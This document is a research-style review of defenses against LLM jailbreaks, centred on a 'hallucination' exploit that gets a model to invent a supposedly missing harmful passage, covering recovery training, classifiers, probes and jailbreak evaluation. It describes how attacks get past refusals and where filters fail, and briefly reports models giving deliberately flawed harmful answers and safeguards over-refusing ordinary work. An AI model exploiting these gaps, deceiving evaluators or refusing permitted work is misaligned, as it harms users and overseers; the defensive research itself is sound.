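Learning to recover from a harmful opening does not fully prepare a model for harmful text that appears later. Lyu and colleagues, who had inserted harmful passages into refusals, also trained models on the insertions that were hardest to recover from. For each harmful request, they placed a 50-token harmful passage at 32 random positions in a refusal and chose the position with the highest value of

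Φ = H − R

H is the average log-probability per token of the harmful continuation, and R is the same average for the most likely of four ways to start refusing again. If the model typically gave the harmful tokens a probability of 0.5 and the refusal tokens 0.1, Φ would be log(0.5 / 0.1), or about 1.6. The model then learned to produce the refusal from that position. This is still supervised training, but the model's current weaknesses determine which examples it receives.

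The table gives attack success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat for harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens. Longer passages always worked better.

| Extra training | Passage inserted into a refusal | Passage at the start of the response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6–85.8% | 75.3–84.3% |
| Recovery from harmful openings, as in Qi and colleagues | 18.4–34.3% | 3.8–20.9% |
| Recovery from the worst insertions | 2.7–5.9% | 6.5–21.2% |

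Adding more ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable, which supports Lemkin's doubts about training harder on familiar examples. Recovery training on harmful openings helped much more against openings than against insertions. Recovery training on the worst insertions worked well against insertions, and it worked about as well against openings as training on openings did.

The results for insertions were similar on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9b, where insertions succeeded at most 10.4% of the time. On Gemma, however, this training protected less well against harmful openings than training on openings did. The openings succeeded 13.8% to 29.2% of the time, compared with 7.1% to 22.6% after training on openings. The repair also reduced GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 34.5% to 2.5%, although the training included no GCG suffixes.

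This repair is more directly relevant to Lemkin's exploit than the others considered here. It shows that a model can learn to stop after harmful text has appeared in its response, even at an unexpected point. GPT-4 did not do this in Lemkin's examples.

Two differences make the inference uncertain. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the harmful request was readable in the prompt, so the model could have learned to resume refusing whenever the request was harmful. Lemkin's prompt disguises the request, so the model would have to recognise the harm from its own response. The inserted passages also interrupted a refusal that had already begun, whereas with a made-up passage the model has no earlier refusal to return to. Repeating the experiment with disguised requests and invented documents would show how much these differences matter.

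### Can reinforcement learning do the same?

Most of these repairs used supervised training, which leaves open whether reinforcement learning could do as well. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The tests used an attack that places harmful material after a harmless beginning, and a set of plain harmful requests.

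Reinforcement learning alone barely helped, as we would expect from the sampling problem in RLHF. Another language model acted as the critic, rewarding safe responses and penalising harmful ones. The attack's success rate fell from 68–81% to 61–72%, and the rate for plain harmful requests fell from 24–28% to 22–25%.

The team then let the model retract text it had written. At any point, the model can generate a special token that specifies how many tokens to delete. The software removes those tokens from the text shown to the user, and the model continues with a replacement. The deleted text remains in the model's context.

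The model first learned to do this from 300,000 supervised examples, which the team made by inserting harmful passages into good answers. It then went through reinforcement learning with these rewards:

- +1 for a safe response with no deletion, or for deleting a harmful passage and continuing safely and usefully
- −0.2 for deleting a harmful passage but continuing badly
- −0.5 for deleting harmless text
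- −1 for leaving a harmful passage in place

These numbers determine when the model should delete a passage. Let v be the probability that the passage is harmful, and suppose that every replacement would be good. Deleting the passage has an expected reward of v − 0.5(1 − v), and keeping it has an expected reward of (1 − v) − v. Deleting is better when v is above 3/7, or about 43%. A larger penalty for unnecessary deletions would raise this threshold, so a developer can adjust the reward to trade safety against wasted text.

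Supervised training alone cut the attack's success rate to 3–6% but left the rate for plain harmful requests at 14–17%. Adding reinforcement learning lowered the rate for plain requests to 1–2%, while the attack succeeded 3–7% of the time. The supervised examples therefore closed the gap in the middle of the response, and reinforcement learning made the model safer on ordinary requests. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

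The fix changes the training examples, the reward and the method, and it depends heavily on the model's new ability to delete text. When the team prevented one of the trained models from using the deletion token, it gave harmful responses to 18% of plain requests, up from 1% and not far below the original model's 24%. The model apparently still began many harmful answers and relied on deleting them. This is a bigger problem for open models, where an attacker could keep the deleted text, than for models running on software that a company controls.

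The result weakens the case against reinforcement learning in general, but it supports a narrower version of Lemkin's conclusion. Rewarding safe responses was not enough when the model rarely encountered situations that needed correction. After supervised examples taught it how to recover, reinforcement learning could build on that behaviour.

### Teaching a model to say that something is missing

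To stop Lemkin's exploit when it asks for a missing passage, training must reward a model more for admitting it doesn't know the passage than for making one up. But Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a wild guess could only raise a model's score.

They propose a penalty for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score for answering is

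p − k × (1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than k / (k + 1). With no penalty, guessing always pays. With a penalty of 3, answering pays only above 75% confidence: at 60% the expected score is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, and at 90% it is 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6. In general, a threshold t needs a penalty of t / (1 − t). (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

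Kalai and colleagues want existing tests to state the threshold in their instructions, so that a model can adjust its caution to match. This would change how people evaluate models, but it would affect training only if developers then trained models to score well on the revised tests.

The same rule can serve as a reward in training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a version in which a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and abstaining earns 0. At a threshold of 75%, these are 0.25, −0.75 and 0, a quarter of the scores above, so the best choice is the same under both. According to the paper, the rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its chance of being right. According to Kalai and colleagues, base models are often well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often they are right, but later reinforcement learning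 can make this calibration worse.

Once the model has noticed that a passage is missing, any penalty for wrong answers makes inventing the text worse than admitting that it is missing, because no invented text can be correct. But if the model is mistakenly 95% confident that it can supply the passage, the expected score with a penalty of 3 is 0.95 − (0.05 × 3) = 0.8, and the rule favours answering. Training would therefore need many examples in which the material is absent.

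Current models still often fail to report missing material. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) removed the images from 1,116 scientific questions and tested 28 models on them. The models explicitly reported that necessary images were missing in only 2,888 of 31,248 answers (9.2%). Some may have detected the gap without reporting it, because the prompts asked for an answer and the remaining text allowed a guess. A missing image is also different from a missing passage. Still, the result gives little reason to assume that newer models would stop Lemkin's exploit at its first step without specific training.

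A test of retrieval systems, which answer questions using a collection of documents, would be closer to Lemkin's setting. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) grades these systems with a penalty of 4, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%. It does not tell them about the penalty, so the score measures how readily they decline to answer in normal use.

### Does more truthfulness cost safety?

Kabir and Tiganj showed that training a model to admit gaps in its knowledge does not necessarily make it more likely to refuse harmful requests. Mahmoud and colleagues found that making a model more truthful can even weaken refusal. They report that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it too, and that both effects occur because the components for hallucination and refusal overlap.

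Their proposed repair changes the training method. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal states into separate features, to distinguish the features for refusal from those for hallucination. It then protects the refusal features during fine-tuning by orthogonalization, which removes the part of a change that would affect them. In the simplest case, with one refusal direction u of length 1, a proposed change g becomes

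g − (g · u)u

The result has no component along u, so fine-tuning can change other behaviour without moving the model in that direction. Mahmoud and colleagues report that their method preserved refusals and performance on ordinary tasks.

Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" may be less risky than the changes that caused this trade-off, because it encourages the model to decline instead of supplying more information. Developers would still have to measure harmful compliance after such training.

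### Reasoning about safety before answering

Deliberative alignment is more general than any of these repairs. This OpenAI method changes the training examples and teaches reasoning models to consult the company's safety rules before answering. A model that applies a rule against disinformation might refuse to write it even if the prompt resembles nothing in its training data.

Early results showed that reasoning did not guarantee this kind of generalization. OpenAI had trained the reasoning of its o1 models on its usage policies, yet Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that past-tense questions succeeded for 78% of harmful requests to o1-preview and 84% to o1-mini. With a different judge, both rates were 50%. The summaries of the models' reasoning often included a note that the request might be harmful, but the models then treated it as a question about history and answered it. These answers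 tended to be less specific than other models' answers, so the success rates probably overstate the danger.

In experiments by Bach and colleagues, the timing of safety reasoning seemed to matter. They gave Qwen3-8B harmful openings for 384 requests. Before their repair, the model explicitly considered safety in 145 responses, but 136 of these were harmful, typically because the reasoning came after the harmful content. After the repair, it considered safety in 231 responses, and 196 of these were safe. The repair did not specifically train safety reasoning, so the team saw this as a side effect of reaching later parts of the response.

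*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write a short assessment of what the user wants, state a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. Reinforcement learning gives the model 1 point if the decision matches the known nature of the conversation and the reply is not empty, and 0 otherwise. Requiring a reply prevents the model from earning the point by stating a decision and never answering. This version needs no reward model, because a simple rule can extract the decision.

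The attacks spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. On five sets of these attacks, training raised the average share of safe responses from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Asking the models to use the same format without this training raised it to only 66.3% and 71.8%, so much of the improvement came from training. Attacks written by people remained harder to stop: after training, 58.5% and 75.2% of responses to them were safe.

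The explicit decision mattered more than the assessment. In a version of the training that used a separate model as judge, removing the decision but keeping the assessment reduced safety on every set. On the attacks written by people, Llama then did worse than with no defence. A model can evidently describe a user's intent and still fail to act on it, as o1 did with the questions about the past.

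The training also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, the rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. The attacks followed fixed scripts, so the results do not show how the models would fare against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

Such an assessment would help against Lemkin's exploit only if the model noticed the disguised harm or the missing part. If it missed both, it would probably decide to comply. The training had its strongest effect around the decision, and the effect faded during the reply, although Ma and colleagues found that the reply also became somewhat harder to corrupt. A developer who wanted the model to stop after mistakenly deciding to comply would still have good reason to train it to recover from harmful text.

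## What can filters outside the model catch?

All of these repairs change the model, so they help only if the model itself recognises the harm or the missing passage. Developers can also run a separate classifier alongside the model and block a prompt or response that it flags. They call such a classifier a filter or a safeguard. (Lemkin's titles use "filter" for something else, the effect of RLHF on the model.)

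There appears to be no published test of a filter against the hallucination exploit, so how well one would work has to be inferred from the exploit's design and from results on other attacks.

### Why the output is easier to check

An input filter has to decode the exploit's disguised opening before it can recognise any harm. The response is in plain language, so an output filter can check it without decoding anything or knowing why the model complied.

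An output filter also adds more protection because its mistakes overlap less with the model's. For a harmful prompt,

P(harm reaches the user) = P(input filter passes it) × P(model complies | passed) × P(output filter misses it | complied)

Suppose an input filter passes 10% of disguised harmful prompts, and the model alone would comply with 10% of all such prompts. If these failures were independent, 1% of the prompts would succeed. But if the same disguises defeat both, 10% succeed and the input filter has added nothing. An output filter that misses 10% of harmful text in plain language would reduce that to 1%.

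Filters are often smaller than the models they guard, to save money, and a smaller model may fail to decode a disguised request that the larger one can. An input filter could flag the disguise itself, but blocking all encoded text would also block puzzles and ordinary programming work.

### Separate filters for input and output

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Anthropic built on this principle. The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, written in ordinary language. A model without safety training generated example prompts and responses for each kind, and the team added variety with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques. The team then fine-tuned one language model to classify prompts and another to classify responses.

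The output filter works while the response is being written. After each token t, it estimates the probability qₜ that the complete response will be harmful, and the system stops the response if qₜ passes a threshold. The main part of the training loss is

−Σₜ [ y × log qₜ + (1 − y) × log(1 − qₜ) ]

where y is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. Every token of a harmful response has the label 1, even in a harmless introduction, so the filter learns to use early signs. As training went on, the team gradually replaced qₜ with the highest score so far, because the system cannot take back a decision to stop. Lemkin's exploit should give such a filter an early sign, since the harmful text comes first.

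Sharma and colleagues measured how much each filter helped on a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the system. The model alone gave harmful answers to about 14% of them. Adding the input filter reduced this to 2%, and using both filters reduced it to 0.5%. However, the filters in this test came from the same model they were guarding, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the system was so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

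A more practical version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. The filters cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts, including some that used techniques absent from the filters' training, from 86% to under 5%. They raised refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and required 23.7% more computation. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

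The output filters did better on unfamiliar disguises than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a disguise can be new to the input filter but still produce a response that is familiar to the output filter. This is the closest evidence that an output filter could stop Lemkin's exploit. They also suggest that some of the unfamiliar disguises made the model's answers worse, and so easier to recognise as suspicious. GPT-4's invented passages were fluent, so an output filter might not have that advantage against Lemkin's exploit.

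A filter can also stop a response too late. When the team cut each blocked response where the filter would have stopped it, 117 of about 10,000 attempts had already produced harmful information. When invited testers tried to break the earlier, stricter system, a software error let them receive up to 128 tokens after the filter flagged the response.

### Reading the prompt and response together

An output filter can miss a response that is harmful only in light of the prompt. Anthropic found this weakness in further tests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which uses an "exchange classifier". This classifier checks the prompt and then, as the model generates its response, checks the two together.

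The passages Lemkin obtained were readable without the prompt, so seeing the prompt would give a filter little additional evidence of harm. An exchange filter could in principle compare the response with the supplied passage and detect that the model had invented the missing part, but Anthropic's filters screen for dangerous content, not unsupported text.

The exchange classifier cost 50% more than the earlier filters. To save money, the team put a cheap filter first and passed only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. In the final version, the cheap filter reads the guarded model's internal states.

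| System | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final version, with internal states | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The first row shows results for the team's newer implementation of the 2025 design. A serious weakness means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The refusal rate includes any genuine attacks that were refused, so the rate of wrong refusals is at most the figure shown.

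The last system clearly costs less, but it is less certain that it is more secure. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the first system and one in the last. If both were equally weak, the last system would still have no more than one of those 14 about 15% of the time by chance, given the number of queries each received. The comparison is also uncertain because the systems guarded different models.

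In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, no attack got the final version to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Experts outside the paid testing programme did find jailbreaks for the two-stage version that worked across the whole subject, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produced such "universal" jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

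### Reading the model's internal states

The final version's first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that computes

qₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

Here hₜ is the list of the model's internal states at token t, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The team averaged the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one unusual token would not block a response.

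The model has already computed hₜ, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. On roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, attackers got past the researchers' best probe about 1.4% of the time. This probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did.

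A probe can detect harm only if the model represents it. Chua and colleagues found that the signal for a request hidden in code was weak at the end of the prompt and stronger once the model was answering. A probe that reads only the prompt might therefore find little in Lemkin's exploit, while one that also reads the response would have a better chance.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested a probe on the first few tokens a model generates after a prefill. Combined with a second probe on the prompt, it reduced the success rate of prefill attacks from 68% to 8% on a Mistral model and from 53% to 0% on a Llama model. The response probe's direction was nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction, with an absolute cosine below 0.04 in six of seven models and 0.112 in the other, so the probe can still detect harm when a jailbreak leaves the refusal signal weak. However, the tests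 used standard prefill templates, whereas in Lemkin's exploit the model writes the opening itself.

Probes also have weaknesses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which focused on cyber misuse, found that probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) points out that checking every token is practical only if developers build the probe into the software that runs the model. It also notes that legitimate security work is hard to separate from attacks.

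Combining a probe with a separate filter worked better than using either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate filters. In the final system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage. That stage combined the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe's and 0.45 for the separate filter's.

### How are current frontier models protected?

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations can apply to use it for cybersecurity work or biomedical research.

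Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the safeguards at the first Fable's launch in June in more detail. The filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. They sent flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. If the filters flagged a hallucination jailbreak, Opus 4.8 would receive the same disguised prompt, so the outcome would depend partly on its safety training.

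An outside test programme of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government restricted access to the model because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that access returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. So a developer can add protection against a known technique within weeks, without retraining the main model.

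The filters also blocked a lot of harmless work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted its refusals as failures. Anthropic later narrowed the biology filter. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the cybersecurity filters would still block some harmless requests as a precaution, and that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

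Protection varies widely between companies. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack tried, and it puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for them above $14,000. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was under $300 each. These tests covered complete systems, including refusal training, so the differences cannot be credited to filters alone. FAR.AI also held back some attacks and assumed an attacker with little expertise.

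OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, likewise describes several layers: alignment training, isolated test environments, safeguards that block misuse, and monitoring.

Government testers have also reported progress. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of request, but vulnerabilities remained. Such comparisons may become harder. In September, Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would reportedly not get to test new models from either company. The institute did test Claude 5.2 in some form, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists its work among the alignment sections of the system card.

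### Harmful text outside the filters' subjects

Much of what Lemkin obtained does not fall under the subjects that Anthropic lists for Fable 5:

| Output from Lemkin's exploit | Do the listed filters cover it? |
|---|---|
| Code for viruses | Yes, as malware development |
| Instructions for making drugs | Probably at launch, when the filters diverted most chemistry requests |
| Instructions for making weapons | Yes for chemical and biological weapons, but the list names no other kinds |
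| Election disinformation, conspiracy theories, extremist propaganda and sexual content | Not listed |

Anthropic also places fraud and scams outside its cybersecurity filters, and says that separate filters block some of the topics left out. Sharma and colleagues went further with their 2025 chemical-weapons filter, training it to pass harmful requests on other subjects, such as making a fake ID or a phishing scam, because those requests counted as harmless for the filter's purpose. An output filter of this kind could scan an invented piece of election disinformation and still let it through.

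Filtering more subjects means wrongly refusing more ordinary requests. If a company ran 20 independent filters and each wrongly refused 0.38% of ordinary requests, together they would refuse about 7%. At 0.05% each, they would refuse about 1%, so filters that are more accurate and cheaper to run make wider coverage more realistic. Disinformation would still be hard to filter, because the same paragraph might be propaganda in one conversation and a teaching example or part of a novel in another.

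### Models that anyone can run

A company can enforce its filters only while it controls the software that runs the model. If it publishes the model's parameters, or "weights", anyone can run the model without the filters. Fixes made through training remain in the published weights, although users can try to undo those fixes with further training.

The AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had cyber abilities similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Filters on a closed model may therefore keep a new cyber ability from attackers for only a few months. They offer even less protection against partisan tweets and propaganda, which GPT-4 could already write in early 2024.

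## How harmful is text the model has made up?

Lemkin's exploit gets a model to make up text, and how much an attacker gains from it depends on the kind of text. An invented drug recipe may not work, in which case an attacker who follows it gains nothing, but an invented story about election fraud can do damage without being true.

### Harm that needs truth and harm that does not

Lemkin lists a wide range of outputs, and only some of them have to be correct to do harm:

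| Output from the exploit | Must it be correct to do harm? |
|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories, extremist propaganda, partisan tweets | No |
| Jokes about historic tragedies, sexual content about an American president | No |
| Instructions for making methamphetamine or a nuclear weapon | Yes |
| Instructions for a terrorist attack | Mostly, although such text could also encourage violence |
| Advice on installing a dictatorship | Partly, but general advice of this kind probably helps nobody much |
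| Code for viruses | Yes, because the code has to run |

Lemkin did not report checking any of the instructions or running any of the code, so the paper is much better evidence of harm for the first two rows than for the rest. Lemkin also thought much of the potential harm from such exploits came from online misinformation, which needs no such check.

Instructions that a model invents can still be correct. For example, it may make up a textbook page but get the chemistry right. Wrong instructions can also be dangerous, since a mistake with toxic chemicals may injure the person following the instructions or their neighbors. Someone who needs a model's help to make a weapon will often struggle to notice its mistakes.

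When text can do harm without being true, the main question is whether the attacker could have obtained it without a jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares plain requests with the same requests under attack. Plain requests for sexual content got unsafe responses 20.31% of the time. No subject exceeded 22.66% under attack, so the attacks added at most 2.35 percentage points for sexual content. For violent crimes, they raised the rate from 1.56% to at least 14.78%. These figures are averages over many attacks, and a single effective attack could add much more.

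### How many jailbroken answers are usable?

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, argued that many apparent jailbreaks are really hallucinations. They described four kinds:

- The response contradicts the request, for example by opposing hatred when the user asked for hateful text.
- It starts on the subject and then drifts to something else.
- It gives instructions that are factually wrong.
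- It is incoherent or repetitive.

This is a broad use of "hallucination". Only the third kind closely resembles the made-up facts discussed so far.

To remove such responses from the count, the team built BabyBLUE, a benchmark with six evaluators. A general evaluator first checks whether the response is harmful, using HarmBench's classifier and then a model without safety training. Two others check whether the text is coherent and whether it uses the details in the prompt. The other three depend on the subject. One runs code in an isolated environment, one compares technical claims with reference answers from human experts, and one measures whether supposedly abusive text is actually toxic, which doesn't depend on whether the text is true.

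Mei and colleagues tested the evaluators on responses to 100 new or modified requests, mostly about weapons, drugs and cybercrime. The table shows attack success rates counted in three ways. GCG here is a version of the automated search for suffixes.

| Model and input | No refusal phrase | HarmBench's classifier | BabyBLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG | 51% | 28% | 9% |
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 77% | 58% | 27% |
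| Vicuna-7B, plain request | 34% | 12% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B, GCG | 70% | 57% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, plain request | 36% | 15% | 15% |

On Vicuna and Mistral, the seven attacks' success rates were 31% to 65% lower under BabyBLUE than under HarmBench's classifier. For plain requests, the rate was 17% lower on Vicuna and the same on Mistral. This suggests that the attacks made answers worse, although plain requests produced only 12 to 15 apparent successes per model.

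Human experts then judged 200 responses and considered 90 of them real successes. HarmBench's classifier counted 110 successes, but the experts rejected 40 of them. BabyBLUE counted 79, and the experts rejected 11. The search for refusal phrases counted 95, but the experts agreed with only 40 of those. Its total was close to the experts' because it missed about as many real successes as it wrongly counted.

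These figures are dated, since the models in the table are from 2023. In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) put incorrect answers in a separate category and still found that a common GPT-4-based judge overstated attack success by 27% on average. They also used older or small models, the newest being GPT-4o-mini.

### A convincing answer can be wrong

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, began with a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. When they tried it, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent. They then wrote and collected 313 forbidden requests that were specific enough to have checkable answers, and scored each response by

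score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and a judge model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing. On 1,361 responses that people had also rated, this score was on average 0.012 higher than the human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores from searching for refusal phrases were on average 0.484 higher than the human ratings.

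StrongREJECT's formula does not measure whether an answer is true, so text invented in a hallucination jailbreak can score highly if it is specific and convincing. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness on 154 responses in which models had answered harmful requests with deliberate mistakes. StrongREJECT counted 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks.

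Wu and colleagues' method splits a response into steps, searches the web for evidence on each one and checks whether the steps are in a sensible order. It still accepted 42.2% of the dishonest responses. Nobody confirmed that every one of these responses was wrong, so some of the acceptances may be correct, but automated fact-checking has not solved the problem. A follow-up check also found that answers could pass without giving the quantities and materials a person would need.

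The team then applied the method to responses labelled as successes in four public data sets. It rejected 58 of the 245 responses overall, with rates of 0%, 22.1%, 34.7% and 51.0% in the individual data sets. A rejection means only that the method disagreed with the original label, which may still be correct.

Wu and colleagues also found that 94.7% of the requests behind 322 multi-step responses needed a correct procedure. The team had selected responses with ordered steps, so this does not mean that truth matters for nearly all jailbreaks. About 60% of the original sample had no such steps, and that group would normally include propaganda.

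According to *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, some frontier models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but contains subtle errors, and more capable models do this better. This complicates any count of jailbreaks, because the attacker appears to have succeeded but has gained little. The paper found that probes on a model's internal states could detect the behaviour, which a judge reading only the response may miss.

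### The jailbreak tax

Checking harmful instructions takes expertise, and even an expert cannot tell from one bad answer whether the jailbreak made it worse or the model never knew the right answer. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions about biology or mathematics, applied eight jailbreaks, and checked whether the answers were right. In another version, they reworded mathematics problems to mention bombs or drugs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse them because of its existing safety training.

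The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that is lost when a jailbreak succeeds:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) / original accuracy

The second accuracy excludes refusals, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers the attacker gets. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. The highest tax from any attack on that set was 91%, which left an accuracy of about 8%. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the tax reached 26%, even though some attacks got past its refusals more than 99% of the time. An attack's success rate gave little indication of its tax.

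Some attacks barely reduced the model's accuracy, including retraining it to stop refusing and filling the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions. Both leave the question itself unchanged. Accuracy fell most when another model rewrote the prompt around the question, often with an invented scenario. The rewriting may lose information, but this is probably not the whole explanation, because one of the attacks that reduced accuracy most included an instruction to preserve the question's core content.

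Souly and colleagues had found a similar drop in answer quality in two experiments with 37 jailbreaks. They tested the jailbreaks on a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both cases, the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

They nevertheless ranked PAIR, a rewriting attack, among the most effective, while Nikolić and colleagues found that it had the highest tax. The difference may come from what each study measured. PAIR keeps rewriting the prompt until a judge model rates the response a success, which favours answers that look good. Such answers can score well for being specific and convincing, but a mathematics answer must be exactly right.

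No one has measured the jailbreak tax of Lemkin's exploit, meaning how much it reduces the accuracy of the model's answers. The tax might be high, because the prompt replaces the attacker's question with a request for a passage, and the model has to produce something that reads like that passage, whether or not it is correct. But answering in plain language, without having to reason in code, might reduce it. Nikolić and colleagues' design could be used to test this by asking the model for a missing passage that should contain the solution to a mathematics problem.

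### Do stronger models change the answer?

Better models should fall for the exploit less often if they invent less. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding made-up facts and 29 points higher at avoiding additions to a text it was given. Lemkin still exploited GPT-4's tendency to add to a given text a year later, so the 29-point improvement had not eliminated it.

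Jailbroken answers from a stronger model are more likely to be accurate. Zhu and colleagues tested Claude models with 28 jailbreaks and five sets of biology questions. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and much of the improvement came from better decoding, because weaker models often could not read the question.

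Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Differences in method help reconcile the two results. The highest jailbreak taxes in the earlier study came from attacks in which another model rewrites the prompt, whereas Zhu and colleagues used only fixed templates and ciphers. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. Their conclusion that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable is well supported for the attacks they tested.

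This is less certain for text the model invents, because Zhu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which list the correct answer among the options. A model that invents instructions has to supply every detail itself. Performance losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and they averaged 40% in a preliminary test on a longer task in which the model worked as an agent. All the models came from one company, whose current filters would block most of the jailbreaks.

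Models still make up text fairly regularly, since current ones seldom report that material is missing. Kabir and Tiganj trained models to comply with harmful requests, and those models also fabricated answers, so a model with its safety training removed may be an unreliable source too.

### Reading an attack success rate

A jailbreak can succeed less often on a newer model and still produce correct instructions just as often, if the newer model's answers are more accurate. Suppose an older model invents the requested passage in 80% of attempts, and 20% of those passages give correct instructions. A newer model invents it in 20% of attempts, and 80% of those passages are correct. Both give the attacker correct instructions in 16% of attempts, although the attack success rate, measured as the share of responses that aren't refusals, has fallen from 80% to 20%. For propaganda, which doesn't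 have to be correct, the same fall would be a real improvement.

Low rates are especially sensitive to mistakes by the judge. As *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) explains, the measured rate depends on the true rate a and on two properties of the judge:

measured rate = a × (share of real successes accepted) + (1 − a) × (share of failures accepted)

In the comparison with human experts, BabyBLUE accepted 75.6% of real successes and 10% of failures. At those rates, if 5% of attempts really succeeded, BabyBLUE would count 13.3% as successes, and about seven in ten of those would be false. The error would be smaller if most failures were plain refusals, which are easy to recognize.

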